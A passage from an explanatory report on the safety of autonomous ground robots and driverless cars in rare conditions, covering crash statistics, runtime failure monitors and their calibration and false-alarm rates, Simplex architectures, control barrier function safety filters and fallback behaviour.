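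The counts may also be unreliable. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The two counts may use different definitions, since a robot can survive a hit.

The reports do support the claim that a robot may detect bad ground too late to get out. Mukhina describes a combat robot that was stuck in mud near the Russian border until two locals on bicycles stopped and pulled it out with a rope. The rescue also shows that civilians can be close to military robots. Small Wars Journal cites the presence of civilians in contested areas as a reason for the limits Ukraine places on robots' autonomy.

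A high loss rate can be worth accepting in a war. Bidochko points out that losing a robot does not add a casualty, and that the alternative may be to send soldiers along the same route. A driverless taxi that failed to arrive four times out of five would be unacceptable because the alternative is an ordinary human driver.

### Average safety and rare conditions

Driverless taxis do very well on that comparison, which is the best evidence against the argument. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common.

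The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 2 that involved no other vehicle, compared with 72. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo raised the human benchmark to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which it estimated at 32% of the total. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer.

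An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result after examining about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The exception was Austin, where the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The institute had to rely on mileage that Waymo provided voluntarily, and it warned that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

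These results make it hard to argue that driverless cars are generally dangerous around people, but they are less informative about unforeseen conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The human benchmark also excludes freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on those roads. Crash rates also leave out some relevant failures, such as when a car blocks a flooded lane or drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

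Even a complete crash rate is an average over common and rare conditions:

*R* = (1 − *q*) *R*<sub>common</sub> + *q* *R*<sub>rare</sub>

Suppose *q*, the share of miles that the cars drive in rare conditions, is 1 in 10,000, or about 27,000 of Waymo's 271 million miles. If 19 of the 182 injury crashes had happened in those miles, the rate there would be about 700 per million miles, about 190 times the human benchmark. The overall rate would still be 0.67 per million miles. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

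The average crash rate is what matters to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver on an ordinary day, but it is a much worse guide to how the cars would perform somewhere less orderly. With the same invented rates, if rare conditions made up 1% of the miles instead of 0.01%, the overall rate would rise to about 7.6 injury crashes per million miles, twice the present human benchmark. Human drivers would probably crash more often there too, so the cars might still be safer, but their record on city streets would not show whether they were.

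## Detecting that a robot has left its envelope

A robot that meets a rare condition can slow down, stop or ask for help only if it detects that something is wrong. A runtime monitor is a component that watches the robot in operation and raises an alarm when the robot's assumptions seem to fail. Most monitors look for symptoms that many unforeseen conditions share, such as a strange camera image or wheels that spin without moving the vehicle.

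### What a monitor can watch

| The monitor watches | It might react to | It can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | A flood warning or the edge of the map | Anything nobody listed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A branch among rapeseed plants | Soft ground that looks firm |
| Disagreement among models | Networks that predict different paths for a pedestrian | A mistake they all share |
| Predicted and actual motion | Wheels spinning in mud | A hazard the robot has not touched yet |
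| Erratic actions | Plans that keep switching from left to right | A smooth drive in the wrong direction |
| Lack of progress | A car stuck behind bollards | A fast drive into danger |

Stated conditions are the easiest to monitor because the software only has to compare a reading with a limit, as Deere's tractor does with its geofence. But the reading is often an indirect sign of the hazard, like the flood alerts that came too late in Atlanta. A robot can also be within every stated limit and still be in a part of its operational design domain (ODD) that its model never learned. Hodge and colleagues consider it essential for safety to know when this happens, but checking the stated limits cannot detect it.

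To measure disagreement, developers can train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on inputs like the training examples, but training doesn't ensure that they agree on other inputs. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (Singh, Aluckal and colleagues, 2026) uses a related signal, a model's uncertainty about where a legged robot's feet will land. That uncertainty distinguished familiar from unfamiliar terrain in simulation and in real settings. In simulation, planning with it reduced errors about what the robot could physically do by up to 37%.

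### Distance from the training data

Many input detectors measure how far a new input is from the training examples. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, since moving the camera slightly changes thousands of them. The detector usually works with features instead, the numbers in a late layer of the network that summarise the input. A common version has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training data and save the features *f* of each example.
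2. Calculate their average *μ* and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. During operation, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new input from the average: *D*² = (*f* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − *μ*).
4. Raise an alarm if *D*² exceeds a threshold.

The covariance matrix lets the detector flag unusual combinations of values that are ordinary on their own. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input with the values 2 and 2 has a *D*² of about 4. An input with the values 2 and −2 is the same straight-line distance from the average, but its *D*² is 80 because the training data almost never contained that combination.

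Seligmann and colleagues use this distance in VLA-FAIL, a monitor for vision-language-action models. Calculating the features of the training data took about an hour for one task. After that, the whole monitor slowed the robot's decisions by 1 to 2%.

The distance is less useful on new tasks. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested it on a simulated robot arm. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a monitor flags and the share of successes it does not flag, so chance is 50%. The distance scored 67% on tasks from the monitor's own training data and 51% on other tasks. Presumably every input from a new task looked unfamiliar, whether or not the arm was succeeding.

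### Wheels that turn too fast

A motion monitor compares how the robot should be moving with how it is actually moving, so the same monitor can react to mud, ice or spilled soap without needing to recognise the ground.

Mars rovers show why this matters. In May 2009 the rover Spirit became permanently stuck in soft soil. A rover can estimate slip by tracking features in camera images, but each calculation took Spirit's computer two to three minutes, and the method works poorly on sand dunes with few features to track. Kilic, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Planetary Rover Inertial Navigation and Wheel Odometry Performance*, describe a cheaper method that uses an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation:

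1. Estimate the rover's speed *v* by adding up the measured accelerations.
2. Calculate the speed of the wheel's rim from its rotation.
3. Calculate the slip from these two speeds and check whether it is above 0.3 or below −0.3.
4. Check whether the two speed estimates differ by more than sensor noise would explain, using a Mahalanobis distance.
5. Report significant slip if both checks exceed their thresholds.

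The rover's true speed is hard to estimate because small errors in acceleration add up. If the software's tilt estimate is off by a tenth of a degree, it counts a small part of gravity as an acceleration of 0.017 m/s². After a minute without correction, the speed estimate would be wrong by about 1 metre per second, which could hide severe slip or show slip where there is none. Kilic and colleagues therefore had the rover stop periodically, so that the software could correct its estimate while the true speed was known to be zero.

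Measuring slip outside a lab is still a practical problem. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) describes slip measurements on a wheeled robot, including on a soapy floor, but the robot's true speed came partly from motion-capture cameras installed around the room. A robot outdoors would need to estimate its speed from its own cameras or lidar.

### Sentinel and later monitors

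Learned policies can fail without any slip or unusual camera image, so some monitors track the policy's behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from tabletop robot arms, which can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

Agia describes Sentinel, which combines a fast check for erratic actions with a slow check for lack of progress. It monitors policies that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the second half of each plan covers the same moments as the first half of the next. When the policy is working properly, the actions planned for those moments should not keep changing from one plan to the next.

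The fast check works like this:

1. Each time the policy plans, draw a batch of possible plans from it.
2. Measure the statistical distance between this batch and the previous one over the moments that both cover.
3. Add the distance to a running total.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that about 95% of successful runs stayed below.

Sentinel compares batches of plans because these policies choose partly at random. A robot that could pass an obstacle on either side may sample a plan to go left and then a plan to go right, even though its view of the situation hasn't changed. Two batches that each contain both options are similar. A batch of left turns followed by a batch of right turns is a much better sign of trouble than a change between two single plans.

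The slow check gives a vision-language model a description of the task, the video so far, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress, then labels the run as fine or failing. Sentinel raises an alarm if either check does.

The two checks catch different failures. In simulated tasks where the robots mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, the fast check alone caught 44% of failures. Adding the other check raised this to 93% and increased false alarms by 7 percentage points. In the real-world test closest to a ground vehicle, a wheeled robot with an arm had to push a chair. Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised 1 false alarm in 10 successful runs. A simpler monitor, which measured how much the policy's outputs varied, caught 6 failures and also raised 1 false alarm. Ten failures is a small sample, though, and a monitor that catches only three-quarters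 of failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Seligmann and colleagues later compared Sentinel's fast check with VLA-FAIL on six tasks using real robot arms, with about 80 runs per task. VLA-FAIL combines the feature distance with a consistency check that needs less computation and compares one plan with the next instead of comparing whole batches. The table gives the average precision score over the six tasks, where 1 is perfect, with the range in brackets.

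| | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's fast check | 0.48 (0.18 to 0.98) | 0.78 (0.61 to 0.92) |
| VLA-FAIL | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.00) | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.96) |

VLA-FAIL was far better on the smaller policy, but the two were about equal on the larger one. Evidently a monitor's score on one policy poorly predicts its score on another, so developers would have to retest the monitor whenever they replace the policy. Seligmann and colleagues also warn against relying on their monitor alone for safety around people.

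FAIL-Detect, the monitor in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), condenses the policy's inputs and outputs into a single score at each moment. It raises an alarm when the score leaves a band calibrated on successful runs. Developers can calculate the score in several ways, and the best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% across them in simulation. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) used one version as a baseline in *ReAP*. This version estimates how probable the current observation would be in a successful run, and its balanced accuracy with a real arm was 89% for stacking plates but 63% for picking up cubes.

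ReAP itself is designed to warn of a failure before the robot acts. One network estimates from the current image whether the run is failing. Another predicts how the image's features will change if the robot carries out its proposed action, and the first network then evaluates that prediction. ReAP scored 90% on the plates, 80% on the cubes and 71% on folding cloth. The prediction added only about 14 milliseconds to each decision. But ReAP needs recordings of failed runs for training, and these are much more expensive to collect with a two-ton rover than with a robot arm and plates.

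### Language models as monitors

A scene can be strange even if every object in it is familiar. In a traffic break, a detector may correctly identify the weaving patrol car, the lanes and the traffic but fail to detect that the road ahead is closed. A language model might interpret the scene correctly using what it learned from its training text.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system with two parts. A fast detector compares a description of the current scene with descriptions of ordinary scenes. If the similarity is too low, a slower language model assesses whether the anomaly matters and how the robot should respond. The experiments cover drones and an autonomous vehicle.

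The fast component is necessary because large models can be slow. In Agia's experiments, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, long enough for a car at 10 metres per second to travel 140 metres. Agia considers this delay acceptable for detecting lack of progress, which is rarely urgent. The model also needed video. With only a single image in a simulated box-closing task, it classed every successful run as a failure, but with video it recognised 91% of the successes.

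*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models judge whether a robot has succeeded. It gave each model the robot's instruction and the recording for 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. The five models built to detect robot failures all scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

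The models did well when success depended on which object had moved and badly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 60% on assembly tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues read one strong model's reasoning closely and found that it tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous, which in a monitor would suppress alarms in doubtful cases. Longer reasoning did not fix this. Cropping the recording to the relevant area raised the best model's score by only 2.3 points.

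All of these recordings show robot arms at a table, and the models judged each attempt after it was over. The models tested also did not include the strongest available in 2026, which may do better. FailBench is therefore only indirect evidence about driving. But the same weakness could plausibly affect a ground robot, because telling whether a tyre is gripping or starting to sink also depends on contact that is visible in only a small part of the image.

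### Setting the threshold

Each of these monitors needs a threshold, and for many of them engineers set it by conformal calibration, which requires only successful runs. Suppose they record 99 such runs, sort the highest score from each run in ascending order, and use the 95th as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%.

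In general, for *n* runs and a permitted false-alarm rate *δ*, the threshold is the score in place

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This works for any kind of score and any network, which makes the method attractive. It does need enough runs. Agia calibrated the chair-pushing monitor on 10, and even with the highest of 10 scores as the threshold, the method can guarantee only a false-alarm rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

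The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will detect failures. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would also require recordings of failures. The limit applies to each whole run, so if a run lasts half a minute, a 5% false-alarm rate means about six false alarms per hour of continuous work.

More seriously, the calculation assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering the runs would not change the probabilities. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve on dry days, so that a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average. If rain raises every score by one standard deviation, the monitor will give false alarms in 26% of safe runs. If fog makes the images blander and lowers every score by one standard deviation, false alarms will fall to 0.4%, but the monitor will probably miss more real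 dangers.

The guarantee therefore holds in the conditions where the engineers calibrated the monitor and weakens as the robot leaves them, which is when the monitor is most needed. Sinha and colleagues describe the same problem with confidence measures in general. A monitor calibrated only in dry weather may still work well in rain, but the calibration does not show that it will.

Engineers can recalibrate the monitor in each new place, but they have to be sure that conditions are normal at the time, because a monitor calibrated in fog will treat fog as normal.

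### Mostly false alarms

Even if the calibration holds, most alarms may be false, simply because the robot is usually fine. Suppose a robot spends 1 second in 1,000 outside its design envelope. Its monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those seconds and in 1% of the others. An average hour then looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope (3.6 s) | 3.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Inside the envelope (3,596.4 s) | 36 s | 3,560 s |

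Only 3.4 of about 39 alarms are right, or 9%. In symbols, with *q* for the share of time outside the envelope, *t* for the detection rate and *e* for the false-alarm rate,

*P*(outside | alarm) = *qt* / (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*e*) = 0.00095 / 0.01094 ≈ 9%

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To make half the alarms correct, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about tenfold, to roughly 0.1%.

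A monitor with good published scores can still give mostly false alarms when abnormal conditions are rare. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) presents a monitor that combines forecasting errors with other signals. When set to detect 95% of abnormal cases in data from a mobile robot, it also flagged 6% of normal ones. If each case were one second of the robot's work and 1 in 1,000 seconds were abnormal, the monitor would raise 216 false alarms an hour, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

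The calculation counts every second as a separate alarm, which overstates the number of interruptions if false alarms come in clusters. Thirty-six consecutive seconds of false alarms would interrupt the robot only once. A false alarm is also much less of a nuisance if the robot slows down briefly than if it stops in a lane. But people who receive mostly false alarms may start to ignore them, and Uber introduced the one-second braking delay in Tempe because it was worried about false alarms.

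A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for the evidence to build up. A method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total:

*C*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *z*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*)

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub> is how far the current score is above its normal level, and *k* is a fixed amount subtracted at each step. The monitor raises an alarm when *C* reaches a threshold. Suppose *k* is 3, the threshold is 6, and *C* starts at zero. A single *z*<sub>*t*</sub> of 5 raises *C* to 2, and an ordinary score then brings it back to zero. Three in a row raise *C* to 6 and set off the alarm.

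### A test on rough ground

Kang and Seo (2026) used CUSUM in *CUSP*, one of the few direct tests of such monitors on a ground vehicle. They used a Husky, a small four-wheeled robot, and recordings of off-road drives in which a person had taken control to prevent an accident. Since the accidents never happened, they could not train the monitor on failures. Instead, three people watched each recording and marked the moment when continuing along the planned path would lead into the hazard.

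Kang and Seo trained a network, CUSP, on 163 of these events. It uses the camera images, the planned path and the robot's speed to estimate the chance of an event within the next four seconds. They tested it and nine other monitors at five new sites with 142 events, setting each monitor's threshold to allow ten false alarms an hour. CUSP caught 85 of the events, and the best of the other monitors caught 26. CUSP's false-alarm rate varied between sites from 7.3 to 12.9 an hour, quite close to the target given that they had set the threshold from only two minutes of normal driving at each site.

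These rates imply about 32 false alarms in nearly three and a half hours of normal driving, so most of CUSP's alarms were probably right. But hazards were unusually frequent in the test drives. If the robot met only one hazard every ten hours, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would raise more than 90 false alarms in those ten hours, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

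The test also shows that unfamiliarity can be a poor sign of danger. Another monitor measured how far the visual features were from those of normal driving. It caught 20 of 50 events at a site where the robot drove into bushes and tree trunks, but only 4 of 92 at the other four sites, where the danger came mainly from side slopes and banks that looked drivable. CUSP caught 45 of those 92. FIPER, a monitor developed for robot arms, caught 21 of all 142 events, though it could not run quite as intended at the sites where a person was steering.

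The opposite error, an alarm about something new but harmless, is clearest in Agia's box-closing task. The policy succeeded with 41% of the unfamiliar boxes, but three monitors that compared the images with familiar ones raised an alarm in every successful run. Sentinel's fast check raised an alarm in about 7% of those runs, because it monitored the policy's actions. Similar errors occur in navigation. In *InFeR* (2025), a study of camera-guided robots, objects such as chairs and tables triggered one detector's alarm too early.

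CUSP avoids some of these errors because it learned from people's judgements of danger, but this training also limits it. At the three sites where a person was steering, it never caught more than about 60% of the events, however many false alarms Kang and Seo allowed. They suggest that the training data contained too few examples of the hazards it missed. A monitor trained to recognise danger can therefore have the same kind of gap in its training data as the policy it monitors.

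### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useful only if the robot still has time to act on it. When CUSP detected an event, it typically did so 3.7 seconds after the marked moment. In 64 of the 85 cases, the alarm came more than two seconds before the person took over, so a slow robot would often have had time to stop. During a 3.7-second delay, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel less than 4 metres, while a car driving at a 40 mph speed limit would travel about 66 metres before it began to brake.

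Part of the delay comes from waiting for evidence. A higher CUSUM threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach. The delay also depends on how well engineers can anticipate the change. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that a CUSUM monitor took 8.2 time steps on average to detect a change when given its statistics in advance, and 12.4 when given no information about it. Unforeseen conditions are by definition closer to the second case. The false-alarm rate was about the same in both cases because it depended on the model of normal conditions.

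Sensor limits also delay detection. Kang and Seo note that a ditch behind a crest is hidden from a low camera until the robot is on top of it. A slip monitor can't detect slip until the wheels are slipping, and in soft soil they may already be digging in by then.

The flooded road in San Antonio would have been a hard test for nearly all of these monitors. The car's software had already detected the water, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs might not have gone off. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the car's plans were erratic, and the car was making progress, so monitors for those problems may not have helped either. A motion monitor would probably have detected a mismatch once the current began to carry the car, but by then the brakes could no longer hold it. A monitor that checked for flood warnings, the crudest of these, probably had the best chance of working, since warnings were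 in effect that day.

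## Safety filters, fallback behaviour and remote help

An alarm makes a robot safer only if the robot then drives differently. Other software can overrule the main controller, the robot can switch to an easier task or stop, or a person can help remotely. Each response depends on its own assumptions, which unforeseen conditions can also violate.

### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, a design for using software that is too complex to verify. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, trusted one takes over before the machine becomes unsafe. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

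In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program reorder the items on a list but not change them, and then check that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, they use the slow one, so the final list is always correct even when the fast program fails.

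A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex instead checks where the command would take the machine. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe these steps:

1. The advanced controller, which may be a learned policy, proposes a command.
2. A decision module works out whether the robot could leave a prescribed safety region before the next check.
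3. If it could not, the command goes through.
4. If it could, the baseline controller takes over.

Engineers need to verify only the decision module and the baseline controller, which makes the design attractive for learned policies. The decision module has to switch while the baseline controller can still save the robot, which may be well before anything looks wrong. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its complex main flight software has a backup that uses control laws from the older 747, so the main software should keep the aircraft in conditions the backup can handle.

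Crenshaw used Simplex in a laboratory where small cars sometimes collided because a vision system misjudged their positions. Afterwards, the system reported the positions correctly at least 99% of the time, and the cars stopped when their positions were uncertain.

Phan and colleagues applied the design to a small ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery gets low, the baseline controller takes the rover back to the last charging station it visited. Their proof relies on a guarantee that driving back takes no more energy than driving out did. A rover that left with a full battery must therefore turn around before it has used half. The guarantee is reasonable on a level floor, but a rover that rolled downhill from the station may need several times as much energy to climb back as it used on the way down.

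*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this weakness more generally. Simplex depends on a model of how the machine moves, and physical damage can make that model wrong. If a cart's damaged wheels add friction, for example, the old safety region may no longer be safe. RSimplex adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's motion departs from the model, and a backup controller that tolerates some departure. But the proofs hold only if the departure has a known upper limit, there is a minimum time between physical failures, and all sensors and actuators work. A rover sinking into mud with a dirty camera may not meet any of these conditions.

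### Filters that adjust commands

Simplex replaces the complex controller completely. A safety filter can be less drastic and change a command only as much as necessary. One common kind uses a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which measures the robot's safety margin in state *x*. The safe set contains every state in which *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. To keep the robot inside it, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every command to satisfy

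*ḣ* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The simplest choice is to multiply *h* by a constant. If the constant is 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, a margin of 1 metre may shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all.

Consider a robot driving straight at a wall. It is at distance *D*, its speed is *v*, and its brakes can slow it by at most *a*. A natural margin is the gap that would remain if it braked fully straight away:

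*h* = *D* − *v*² / 2*a*

If *u* is the robot's acceleration, with negative values for braking, the margin changes at the rate *ḣ* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*). With *α* as a constant, the barrier condition becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh* / *v* − 1)

The table gives the limit for a robot still travelling at 10 metres per second, with *a* = 5 m/s² and *α* = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
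|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

At each moment the filter picks the permitted command closest to the planner's. If the planner commands a steady speed, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 20 metres from the wall. The filter then brakes the robot, gently at first and harder as the margin shrinks.

Ames and colleagues prove that any reasonably smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the robot in the safe set, as long as a permitted command always exists. In this example, full braking is permitted whenever the margin is zero or more. Engineers can also build *h* from other manoeuvres, such as a swerve. They calculate how the robot would move from its current state and use the smallest margin during the manoeuvre as *h*.

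### When the ground does not match the model

The proof takes the braking limit *a* as given, but *a* depends on the ground. Suppose the ground in front of the wall is wet clay, where the robot can slow by only 2 m/s². It now needs 25 metres to stop, but the filter lets it keep its speed until it is 20 metres away. Even with full braking from there, it would hit the wall at 4.5 m/s. Because the filter brakes gently at first, the robot would instead hit it at about 5.5 m/s.

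Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of its safe set, and that the barrier condition then drives it back. This is useful for a car that drifts slightly over a lane line. In the braking example, however, a negative margin requires harder braking than the robot can do.

Engineers can design the filter for the worst case, such as braking at only 2 m/s². The robot then stops in time on clay, but on dry ground it has to start slowing 35 metres from the wall instead of 20. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) compares a worst-case filter with one that adapts during driving, in a simulation of a car following another car against an unknown resistance. The worst-case filter kept an unnecessarily large gap, while the adaptive one let the car drive closer to the true limit and kept it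 safe without a perfect estimate of the resistance.

Cornering is harder to model than resistance along a straight road. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) reports that off-road vehicles often corner quite differently than the simplified models in their controllers predict, and that existing controllers that combine steering with stability do not correct for the difference while the vehicle is moving.

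A filter can sometimes measure the ground's effect instead of predicting it. *Demonstrating HOUND* (Talia, Schmittle and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-tenth-scale off-road car with a rollover filter that needs only a wheel-speed sensor and a motion sensor. The filter first limits the steering angle as if the tyres never slipped. This limit is stricter than necessary because real tyres do slip, so the researchers loosened it slightly. If the measured sideways acceleration still exceeds the tipping limit, the filter reduces the steering until the acceleration falls, however much the tyres are slipping. The car covered 50 km on four kinds of terrain.

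This works because the sensor can detect a dangerous acceleration before the car tips over. No sensor on the car measures the grip of ground it has not reached, so the same method would not protect the robot approaching the wall.

### A margin for soft soil

In *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs*, Naik, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) build a safety margin into the ground model. They assume each of the three soil values in Bekker's sinkage formula could be up to 20% higher or lower than usual, and calculate the deepest sinkage within that range.

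A 20% margin on the soil values can change the predicted wheel sinkage by much more than 20%. With the paper's values for loose dune sand, a wheel 30 cm wide pressing down at 20 kilopascals should sink about 7 cm, or about 12 cm in the worst case within the margin.

The monitor works alongside an ordinary planner and responds in stages:

1. If any ground within sensor range exceeds the limit for sinkage or slope, the vehicle slows to 2 metres per second, even if its path avoids that ground.
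2. The monitor adds a buffer around the bad ground, wide enough for the vehicle to turn away.
3. If the path enters the buffer, the planner looks for another route while the vehicle keeps moving slowly.
4. If no new route arrives in time, the vehicle halts at the last place that the monitor judged safe.

The vehicle returns to normal speed after ten clear checks in a row. The researchers tested the monitor on ten simulated maps, each 100 metres square, and counted how often the vehicle entered ground that exceeded the limits.

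| Soil margin | Distance | Time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 125 m | 25.0 s | 12 |
| ±5% | 130 m | 27.6 s | 5 |
| ±20% | 148 m | 39.5 s | 1 |
| ±25% | 156 m | 45.8 s | 0 |
| ±30% | 165 m | 52.3 s | 0 |

Naik and colleagues consider ±20% the best compromise. It prevented 11 of the 12 violations, but the trip took 58% longer. None of the random maps led to a halt, so they staged a halt to test that step.

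Monitoring was easier in the simulation than it would be in a real field, because the monitor had the exact shape of the ground and, within sensor range, the type of soil. A real vehicle would probably have to guess the soil type from camera images, and a wrong guess can matter much more than a 20% error. By the same calculation, a wheel on ordinary field dirt sinks about 3 cm in the worst case. If the "dirt" is actually dune sand, the wheel should sink about 7 cm, far outside the margin. The researchers have checked the soil model with static loads on a bench but have not yet tested the monitor on a vehicle.

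### Filters that avoid unfamiliar states

Engineers cannot write a formula for every hazard, so some recent filters learn the safety margin from data. They use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. The filter is trained on these predictions to estimate a value *V* for each state, which is roughly the smallest margin the robot would reach even if it did its best to stay safe. If an action would lead to a state where *V* is too low, a learned safety policy takes over. This policy plays a similar role to the backup controller in Simplex but, unlike that controller, has not been verified.

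The main difficulty is that the world model can predict a safe outcome that would never happen. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car was heading into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

The safety filter UNISafe uses several networks to predict the next state. If the networks disagree too much about an action's result, the filter treats that result as a failure to avoid. UNISafe was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 different starting positions.

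| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary learned filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but it also changed more than a third of the arm's actions. Seo and colleagues do not claim that it prevents every failure, and they assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

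As with other monitors based on disagreement, the networks can all make the same error. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still matched each other inside the zone, and the car hit an obstacle despite the existing filters, including UNISafe.

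Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera then records. As the prediction errors grow, the filter checks a wider range of states around the next prediction and acts on the worst of them. It intervened early enough for the car to avoid the obstacle. But the errors appear only after the car has entered the slippery zone, so the method presumably needs some distance between the edge of the zone and the obstacle.

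Neither method can recover information that the world model has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only states that the compression keeps apart. If firm clay and soft clay produce the same compressed image, the filter gives both the same margin.

### What a robot can fall back to

When a robot cannot carry on, it normally switches to a fallback meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The name is somewhat misleading because the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that SAE J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

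The table ranks the main options from least to most disruptive.

| Option | Why it helps | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | At half the speed, braking takes a quarter of the distance | The ground is too soft at any speed |
| Restrict the task | The robot avoids what it can no longer do safely | The remaining task has the same hazard |
| Retreat | The ground behind has just held the robot's weight | Water has risen, or the battery is too low |
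| Stop | It needs little more than working brakes | The robot is in a dangerous place |

A robot should usually take the least disruptive option that deals with the problem. It also has to choose early, because options can disappear. For example, a vehicle can slow down and turn back at the edge of a bog, but once its wheels sink, it can only stop.

*Safety Diagnostics and Degraded Operational Modes for Off-road Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicles* (Dantuluri and Pisu) proposes a formal way to restrict a vehicle's task when it loses some of its abilities. The vehicle shifts to a "reduced operational domain", a smaller operational design domain (ODD) that it can still handle. For example, if snow limited how far its cameras could see, it might keep to open ground at low speed.

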